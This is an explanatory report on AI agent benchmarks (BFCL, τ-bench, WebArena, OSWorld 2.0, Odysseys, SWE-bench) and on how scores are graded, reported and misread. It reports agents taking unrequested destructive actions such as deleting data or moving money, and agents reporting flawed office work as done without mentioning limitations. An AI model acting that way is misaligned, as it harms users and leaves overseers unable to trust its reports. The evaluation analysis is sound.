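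The choice of benchmarks still affects rankings under this method. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, so it led overall because mathematics counted for enough to outweigh its lower score on software engineering.

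Some index makers reject the labor market as a guide to which fields to test. The consultancy SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in eleven fields where it expects advanced models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of GDP, or from the government's job categories, is a mistake for anyone tracking the most advanced models, because AI's economic effects are so uneven. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index.

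These weights are reasonable for a buyer deciding whether an expensive model is worth its price, but they rely on the authors' own forecast of where AI will matter.

### How one score reached the news

OpenAI's results table labels GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 as "offline set, partial score", and readers can misread the score if it is repeated without that label. "Offline set" means that the agent took only the tasks that work without internet access, according to a footnote, so the score doesn't cover the live internet. "Partial score" means that agents can earn credit for tasks they complete only in part, so 72.6% isn't the share of tasks that the agent finished.

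In the main text of the same launch page, OpenAI gives the 72.6% as a score on OSWorld 2.0 and mentions the offline set only in the footnote. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, then reported 72.6% against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with neither qualification beside the numbers. The two models can still be compared, because both were tested on the same subset with the same scoring. But a reader could easily conclude that the agent completes almost three quarters of ordinary computer tasks, which the result does not establish.

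A missing detail about the scaffold can matter more. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar environments where it must explore, work out how things behave and find its own goals, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra using its own scaffold, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", according to a footnote. The same model scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard scaffold.

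The Next Web (2026) compared the 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%. OpenAI's footnote mentions the special scaffold only for GPT-6 Astra, so the 7.8% probably came from the standard one. If so, the improvement on the same scaffold was about 55 points, not 92, which is still very large but smaller than the coverage implied. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) kept the qualification by giving both scores in its full headline.

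Headlines can also present a test result as a general ability. The robotics improvement behind Gangwar's (2026) headline, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, was real, as Anthropic's robotics score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. But Anthropic's table shows that the robots were simulated and that the company ran the test itself. Anthropic's launch post made the narrower claim of substantial progress on "robotics evaluations".

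These cases show what developers and journalists published. Any effect on public beliefs about AI is inferred, and measuring it would take a different kind of study. For instance, researchers could show randomly chosen readers the OSWorld score with or without its label, then ask how many everyday computer tasks they expect the agent to finish.

Readers also see contrary news, so the result isn't obvious in advance. Epoch AI's Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, on tasks from Epoch's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index.

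## Single-turn tool use and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

Neither launch table included function calling, although most early tests of tool use measured little besides that. The standard benchmark for function calling is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), run by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Models have become good at choosing and formatting a single call but do much worse in multi-turn conversations. Part of that gap comes from how the leaderboard scores conversations.

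### How a grader marks a call without running it

In this invented example of a single-turn task, a user wants to know what the weather will be in Oslo on 12 December 2026, and the model can choose between two functions:

```
get_forecast(city: string, date: string, unit: string = "celsius")
get_past_weather(city: string, date: string)
```

The model writes:

```
get_forecast(date="2026-12-12", city="Oslo")
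```

The grader parses this text into a syntax tree, with the function name at the root and a branch for each argument, containing its name and value. It then compares the tree with an answer key.

| Check | Answer key | Model's call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | get_forecast | get_forecast | Pass |
| Argument names | city and date, with unit optional | date and city | Pass |
| Types | All strings | Both strings | Pass |
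| Values | "Oslo" or "Oslo, Norway"; "2026-12-12" | "Oslo"; "2026-12-12" | Pass |

Under the version of the rules in *UniACE* (2026), the function name must match exactly, including capital letters, so "Get_Forecast" would fail. According to *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), the grader ignores argument order and spacing, and allows for default values. But *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) notes that it requires the correct types. The number 20261212 would fail as a date here, even though a person would understand it.

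This test checks the structure of a call instead of running the tool, so a weather service, for example, doesn't have to exist. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues explain that this let them scale the benchmark to thousands of functions. *Notation Matters* (2026) points out that it also avoids the cost and variability of using a language model as the judge. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a run of 4,441 BFCL prompts took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, or 0.6 seconds per prompt, but the paper tested only small models.

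A high score shows that a model can reliably pick the right function from a list and write a call that software can execute. More complex tasks depend on this skill, and Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a UK government collection of tests, uses the benchmark to check models before harder evaluations. But because the test ends with the call, the score does not measure whether the model would recover from an error message or an unexpected result.

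Some single-turn prompts test whether a model will refrain from calling a function when none of those offered fits the request. Scores on these "irrelevance" prompts are misleading on their own, because a model that can hardly call functions at all will do well. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), a model specialized in mathematical proofs scored 96% on irrelevance and 11% on simple Python calls. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) recommends treating such results as outliers.

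### From single calls to conversations

The leaderboard was online by March 2024 (Willison, 2024, *13th March 2024*). Its first version used prompts written by experts, and the second added "live" prompts contributed by users. The third added conversations in which the model acts on simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account. After each turn, the grader compares the state of those services with the state a reference solution produces. The fourth added web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

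Single-turn prompts still make up most of the benchmark, including 3,641 (82%) of the 4,441 prompts in the three groups that run offline. The other 800 are conversations. But single-turn prompts count for only 30% of the total score under the weights that *bfcl guide*, a set of study notes, takes from the source code. The table applies those weights to the results that *TOUMAII* (2026) reports for Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model.

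| Group of tests | Added in | Share of total score | Granite 4.1 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, written by experts | Version 1, by March 2024 | 10% | 87.0 |
| Single-turn, contributed by users | Version 2, 2024 | 10% | 76.5 |
| Irrelevance | Versions 1 and 2 | 10% | 76.0 |
| Multi-turn | Version 3, by October 2024 | 30% | 23.0 |
| Web search and memory | Version 4, 2025 | 40% | 17.3 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **37.8** |

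The weighted total matches the one *TOUMAII* reports, which confirms the weights. The three single-turn rows average 80, more than twice the total, so the maintainers' weights largely remove the advantage a model would get from the number of single-turn prompts. However, the total includes Granite's 1% score on web search, with a weight of one fifth, even though the researchers had excluded web search from their evaluation because it needs an outside service. If Granite had scored as well on web search as on memory (33.6%), its total would have been 44.3.

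### How large the gap is

Larger models show the same pattern. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Qwen3-32B scored 96% on both simple Python calls and choosing among several functions, but 81% on the user-contributed version of the function-choice task. In conversations, it scored 63.5% with complete information, 50% when a needed function was missing at first, and 38.5% when the user left out a needed value.

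Some of this drop occurs because one failed turn fails the whole conversation. The conversations with complete information average 3.7 turns, so a model that handled each turn correctly 88% of the time would complete only about 63% of them.

But models also do worse when the work itself stays the same. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), average accuracy across eight models was 36 percentage points lower when tasks were spread over several turns than when the same tasks were stated all at once. The drop was much smaller in programming, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or above 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

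Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report the newest multi-turn results in *CAREFUL-Bench*. They ran the 800 conversations themselves and also rescored each one, failing any in which the model needlessly repeated a change or took a destructive action that the reference solution did not include. They counted deleting data, moving money and contacting other people as destructive.

| Model | Complete information | Missing function | Missing value | Long context | Mean | Mean after rescoring |
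|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 36.1 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model specialized in function calling, scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the official scoring but lower after the rescoring. When a function was missing, it often called a destructive one instead, making 104 unrequested destructive calls in those 200 conversations. The official grader penalizes such a call only if it changes the final state or prevents a later step.

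Running all 800 conversations still cost only $2.75 with Haiku and $51 with Sonnet, or about 6 cents per conversation with Sonnet. Most of the cost is for input, because the software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step.

### What happens when a model asks a question

In half of the conversations, a function or a value is missing at one turn, and the benchmark defines asking for it as the correct response. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the grader skips this turn. Suppose a user asks to buy shares without naming the company. The grader neither penalizes the model for guessing on that turn nor rewards it for asking. If the model asks again on the next turn, when the script supplies the name, it fails the conversation because the scripted user can't reply. The maintainers removed a check for the skipped turn in November 2024.

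Liu and Han measured the decision to act or hold back directly, with 223 pairs of conversations that are identical except for the withheld information. A model should act in the complete version and hold back in the incomplete one, so a model that always acts or always asks scores 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%, the highest of seven models, although it came sixth on the official score for the same incomplete conversations. The top five models were within four points, so their order is uncertain. Models differed much more in how often they held back, from 52% to 78%.

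Adding an instruction to act without asking questions raised GPT-5.4's official score by between 13.5 and 23.5 points, depending on the category, but did not measurably improve its decisions about when to act. Many of the gains came from conversations in which the model, without the instruction, had received the missing information and then stopped. A low multi-turn score can therefore reflect a habit of stopping or asking questions as well as an inability to use tools.

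Kovalenko and Redchych tried a scripted user who answers the model's questions. Haiku's mean score rose by 4.4 points, mostly because it got replies to clarifying questions. Haiku rarely asked for permission. In 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such action. This is less alarming than if the actions had been unexpected, because the users had already asked for them and many people would find a second confirmation annoying.

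### Whether single-turn tests still dominate

Single-turn tests dominated tool-use evaluation in 2023 and 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) observed in *τ-bench* that existing tool benchmarks, including BFCL, gave the model all the information it needed in one initial instruction. By late 2026, single-turn tests no longer dominated the launch tables or the BFCL leaderboard, which gave 70% of its weight to conversations, web search and memory.

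Single-turn tests remain common in research on smaller or specialized models. For example, *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* measures tool use only with single-turn prompts, and the work on speech models uses spoken versions of such prompts. Liu and Han still describe BFCL as among the benchmarks most cited at model releases. That is probably truer of releases of open models such as Qwen than of launches by Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody appears to have counted published results by year, so the timing of the shift is approximate. But single-turn tests probably distort the public picture of the leading agents less than they did in 2024.

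### Simulated customers and repeated success

τ-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, tests tool use inside a conversation that nobody has scripted. A language model plays a customer with private instructions. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it must find out what the customer wants. The original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

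In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes, regardless of the steps it takes, if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore pass even if it processed the return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

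To measure reliability over repeated attempts, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance, eight attempts all succeed with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate:

**pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)**

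Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, both attempts succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 62%.

The 17% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same average but a pass^8 of 80%. Real agents fall in between. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail attempts, which would imply a pass^8 of 2% if all tasks were equally hard, but its actual pass^8 was about 25%.

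Later versions made the tasks harder and corrected some of the old ones. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added telecom support, in which the agent must guide a customer who also has tools. The Princeton leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. A March 2026 release, τ³-bench, included corrected tasks and a new banking domain, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) reports that the release has 375 tasks.

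Sierra's *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks but do far worse in banking. The banking agent must search 698 documents, and an average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from about 19 documents. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass^1 of 24.7% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. These rose only to 39.7% and 26.8% when the researchers gave it the right documents, so finding information was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6% while doing its own searching.

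The newest successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has a coding agent build a customer-service agent instead of serving customers itself. The coding agent receives a business's records, a budget for running the finished agent and, in some tasks, access to a simulated client who knows requirements that the records omit. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on simulated customers that the coding agent has never seen. Because the original airline and retail tasks are public, *τ^τ-Bench* also changes every policy value in those domains to prevent models from relying on memory.

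Claude Opus 5, the best of the coding agents tested, built products that passed 23.9% of these tests on average across 53 tasks, compared with 82.2% for reference agents written by experts. The coding agents searched the records by keyword instead of reading them in full, and usually kept the first design that ran. They also asked the client almost no questions, even when one would have revealed a missing requirement.

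## Web and computer use from WebArena to OSWorld 2.0

In web and computer-use tests, a model has to work through pages and programs designed for people, whereas function-calling tests give it a list of functions. Leading agents now complete most of the short web and computer-use tasks. Scores were much lower on the longer tests that researchers built in 2026, partly because of step limits and grading rules, but they have improved quickly since.

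### How WebArena works

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* as a web test that could be repeated exactly. It contains working copies of four kinds of website, filled with data from real sites: an online store, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a store's content. It also includes a map, an encyclopedia and some manuals. Evaluators run everything on their own machines and can reset it to the same starting state.

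WebArena covers four kinds of site, which its authors chose by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories. This may be why one of the four is a tool for software developers. Its 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, with the blanks filled in differently, so the benchmark has less variety than its size suggests.

The agent can receive each page as a screenshot, as HTML, or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's links, buttons and other elements. If the elements are numbered, the agent can reply with an action such as "click [1582]", and it then receives the result.

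In one task, the user wants the agent to post a question on the forum about whether they need a car in NYC. The agent has to find the right section, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The grading program then does the following:

1. It finds the address of the agent's latest post.
2. It checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", the forum's New York section.
3. It opens the post and checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

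The agent can take any route to this result, but the check is loose enough that a post offering to sell a car in NYC would also pass.

For tasks that ask for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Some answers must match exactly, others need only contain certain words, and GPT-4 judges answers that could have many wordings. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the store doesn't list, and the agent should say so.

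The best GPT-4 agent succeeded on 14.4% of WebArena's tasks in 2023. When its instructions told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, it scored only 11.7%, because it gave up on more than half of the possible tasks. Five computer science students succeeded on 78% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Zhou and colleagues described the tasks as "long-horizon", but tasks that take a person two minutes are now considered short.

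About eighteen months later, a specialized scaffold reached 61.7% on WebArena, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, since neither of the two autumn launch tables counted earlier includes the benchmark. Some recent descriptions are even more outdated; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the best agents at 35–45%.

An agent that made fewer mistakes than the students could score above their 78%. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the human score as evidence that many of the tasks cannot be done, and uses a checked subset of 165 tasks instead. Some tasks may well be faulty, but Zhou and colleagues traced half of the students' failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and unfinished work, and found that the rest had gone further off target.

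### Recorded pages and live sites

Mind2Web, also from 2023, has about 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, far more variety than WebArena's handful of sites. But its pages are recordings of people doing the tasks, so an agent can see only what the recording captured. Scoring compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones, so an agent that uses the search box where the person used a menu can lose credit even though its route would have worked.

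Live tests such as WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web run agents on real websites. Products sell out, layouts change, and some sites use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors), so two agents tested a month apart may face different tasks. Navi-Bench reduces this problem by generating its questions and success criteria from the current date and each site's current state.

Evaluators also can't inspect a real store's database, so WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web have a language model examine the record of the attempt and decide whether the agent succeeded. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared Online-Mind2Web's judge with human judgments of 120 runs. The judge agreed with people 75% of the time. It rejected 30% of the runs that people accepted, and people rejected 16% of the runs that it accepted, so it would report about 17% fewer successes than people did. These runs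 were long, though, and the judge may be more accurate on the shorter tasks it was made for.

### Short tasks are close to saturation

The first version of OSWorld extended this kind of testing from websites to the whole desktop, including office software, an image editor and an email program. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs. By August 2026, the top agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, had a success rate of 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% with no special scaffold and a limit of 100 steps.

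Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports even higher scores on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The company had planned to release the tasks as a benchmark but found no fair way to make them hard enough to separate the top models on browser use. The top models lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50.

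The 98% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks done perfectly. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points across all the models, agents reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. Someone relying on these agents would still need to check important files.

### Longer web tasks in Odysseys

Jang and colleagues built Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks on the live internet, because they considered existing web benchmarks too short, too often limited to one site, and nearly saturated. They recruited 248 people in the US and UK to describe tasks from their own browsing histories, and kept 696 of the 2,380 descriptions. GPT-5.4 then combined related descriptions into longer requests, which became 90 of the tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 and selected the last 80 from harder tasks that GPT-5.4 had made by expanding single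 descriptions.

The parts of these tasks are therefore real, but it's less certain that anyone would combine them in one request. One easy task is to find a Brussels sprouts recipe, the available colors of a cooking pot and a video about installing a dishwasher. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with game dates, transport, accommodation and local food.

Each task has 3 to 12 requirements. A language model checks them one at a time against the agent's actions and screenshots, and the agent succeeds only if it meets them all. The results matched human judgments on 93% of runs, much more often than the single overall judgment described above did. The table shows the share of tasks on which the two best models met every requirement within 100 steps.

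| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The low scores on hard tasks are weak evidence that agents can't manage long web tasks, because Opus ran out of steps on 39% of tasks. When the researchers allowed 200 steps, its overall success rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, and its rate on a set of 76 hard tasks rose from about 10% to 64.5%. The paper's conclusion describes performance as "plateauing as step budgets increase", which is wrong for Opus, its best model. The description fits a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved one of the 76 hard tasks in its first 100 steps and no more in the next 100.

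Even with 200 steps, Opus sometimes collected information thoroughly but never wrote the document the user wanted. It also abandoned good progress to try a program that didn't work, and got stuck partway through tasks with many similar items. In four of the seven tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored zero, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then stopped after a few steps.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the first version. The number of calls depends on the agent and its settings. The same model made 597 when it could send several at once, while GPT-5.5 made 150.

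In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to read the company's instructions, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change the task. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model. The grader checks the final state against a list of requirements, with an average of 27 per task. Ordinary programs do most of the checking, and a language model's judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

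The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks within 500 steps. Its partial score, the average credit for the requirements it met, was 54.8%. Newer models have done considerably better, according to Steel.dev, a website that tracks published results.

| Agent | Tested by | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's creators | 13.0% | 49.5% |
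| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's creators | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Fable 5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8, but Anthropic changed some tasks and grading rules for its run. The benchmark's creators also revised the tasks and grading in August. The improvement is too large, and appears in too many companies' results, to come only from these changes, though its exact size is uncertain.

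Anthropic's November launch table uses another version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, on which Fable 5.1 scored 83.5%. If that is a partial score, switching benchmark versions raised the model's result by 5.6 points, almost as much as the later improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

The choice between full completion and partial credit also affects rankings. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but completes fewer tasks. Epoch AI charts full completion, whereas Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because partial scores separate them better. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) mistook Simular's partial score for a success rate and wrote that agents could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help, although Simular's agent fully completed just over a quarter.

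The benchmark's tasks are longer but are still not representative of computer work. Trained annotators created about 90% of them after learning the software from tutorials, documentation and practice. Only a few came from interviews with practitioners. Research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of the benchmark. The typical task is also much shorter than a project lasting days or weeks.

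### Why scores fell

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The newer tasks have more steps, harder kinds of steps, and more checks that an agent must pass before a task counts as complete.

All-or-nothing grading explains part of the 63-point drop, but no more than 34 points. Both scores use it, but a single mistake is more likely to fail a task that has 27 requirements. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scores 54.8% on the new tasks. Partial credit could not lower its 83.5% on the old tasks, so the gap would still be at least 29 points.

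The grading method can also lower scores on shorter tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used language models to judge whether agents had met more than 2,800 subgoals across some 300 computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score could reflect mistakes that a check of the final result would miss, but an agent could also lose credit for reaching a correct result in an unexpected way.

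The evidence on task length is harder to interpret, because the longest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 may also have more requirements and harder steps. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Even the rate on the shortest tasks is far below the roughly 80% that leading agents reached on the first OSWorld, but these tasks can still take twenty times as long as a typical task in the first version.

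A better test of length keeps the task the same and changes only what surrounds it. The web agents mentioned earlier were tested this way, and they did far worse inside a longer history. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, they mostly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves, even though the relevant information was still available to them. The study is from 2025, so current agents may cope better. *ChainWorld* (2026) offers another way to isolate length by joining existing OSWorld tasks into longer sequences, which adds steps but no new kinds of step.

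There is also good evidence that some individual steps are harder. OSWorld 2.0 averaged five models' partial scores on each task that takes a person less than 30 minutes. The average was below 0.3 on 44% of these tasks and above 0.7 on only 11%. Neither great length nor all-or-nothing grading can explain those results. One cause is timing. A person can easily close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. The evidence is limited because the five models included some weak ones and the percentages could come from as few as nine tasks.

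Most of the new difficulty comes from handling information rather than from clicking. Agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to work out unstated facts, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or notice changes. In one purchasing task, new messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers, but agents kept to their earlier decisions. Agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

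Step limits mattered less for some agents in OSWorld 2.0 than in Odysseys. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps when it could send several actions at once, so the limit probably stopped few of its runs. But Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, benefited from a higher limit. Its partial score was 49.1% with 500 steps, compared with 39.8% under a lower limit on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*.

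The published breakdowns therefore support all three explanations for OSWorld 2.0, but they don't show how much of the remaining 29 or more points is due to length and how much to harder steps. For Opus 4.6 on Odysseys, the 100-step limit was the largest single cause of failure, so its original score is poor evidence that agents cannot do long web tasks.

### Blocked pages and awkward interfaces

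Live web tests can also understate ability when a site blocks an agent. Odysseys' judge is told to mark a requirement as failed if a CAPTCHA or an access error prevented the agent from meeting it. Agents sometimes got around such problems. Opus 4.6 retrieved archived copies of pages it couldn't open, and GPT-5.4 read a page's source code in 23 runs, for instance when a product page failed to display properly.

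Blocked pages probably caused only a minority of the failures on Odysseys, because they aren't among the three problems that Jang and colleagues identify behind most of Opus's remaining failures with 200 steps. However, Jang and colleagues had already removed tasks that required a login and checked that agents could reach the sites. This makes the results cleaner but excludes much of what people do online, such as banking and managing email.

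Requiring an agent to use a visual interface can also understate its ability. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher on the same office tasks, at a half to a third of the cost. The score with code is more relevant to someone who only wants a correct spreadsheet, but the browser score is the relevant one for software that has no other interface.

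Self-hosted sites have the opposite bias. WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 use them partly to avoid CAPTCHAs and other blocks, so their scores measure what an agent can do once it has access to a site. An agent that can book a hotel room on a self-hosted copy may still be blocked on a real hotel's website.

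## Narrow coding and SWE-bench

Researchers can copy a code repository exactly, unlike the live web, and the copy can include the tests its developers wrote. SWE-bench uses those tests for grading and became the standard measure of coding agents. Models have since passed more than 80% of the tasks in each of its two best-known successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. These scores reflect real progress on small, well-described changes, but both benchmarks contain many faulty tasks, and code that passes the tests is often not ready to use.

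### How a past bug becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where developers share code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. *SWE-bench* (2023) used 2,294 past issues from 12 popular Python repositories, along with the pull requests that resolved them. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 850 of the tasks, or 37%.

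In one Django task, the login function searches the database for a user even when nobody has supplied a username, and the issue asks for this to stop. The test works as follows:

1. Evaluators restore the repository to its state before the developers fixed the problem.
2. The agent receives the repository and the text of the issue, and changes the code.
3. The grader runs tests that the agent has not seen, including some that failed on the old code and some that already passed.

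The agent solves the task only if every test passes. Django's developers fixed this bug with two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing. An agent can fix it differently and still pass.

Evaluators also have to stop agents from looking up the answer. In the runs described in its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI deletes the part of the repository's history that contains the fix and blocks network access.

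Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some of the unsolved tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and in August 2024 published 500 of those that passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified. The review improved the quality of the tasks but not their variety, since they come from the same 12 repositories.

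### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By February 2026, the best score on Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the benchmark. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

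- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, has tests that import a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task didn't describe. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
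- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both the problem description and the exact fix from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

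Contamination raises scores, unlike unfair tests, which lower them. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its examples prove that contamination exists, but they don't show how much of the gain it caused, because OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks or the scores without them. A model that remembers a two-line fix might also have solved the task without having seen it.

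### Why 59.4% is not the flaw rate for Verified

OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed. Unfair tests cause failures, so they were bound to be more common in this group than in the full set. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of all 500. If 5% of the 362 unaudited tasks had similar flaws, the total would be about 20%. Even 16.4% is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% for the full set, although Epoch may have used a different standard.

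Auditing only failures also misses tests that are too lenient, because those tests accept bad solutions. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence that code accepted by SWE-bench's tests can fail the developers' broader tests. The share of Verified tasks with any kind of flaw is therefore unknown, and the audit can't provide an upper limit.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The leading model was already within three points of that, so further gains on Verified would have been hard to interpret even without contamination.

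### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of real repositories, but they are meant to be longer and more realistic. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

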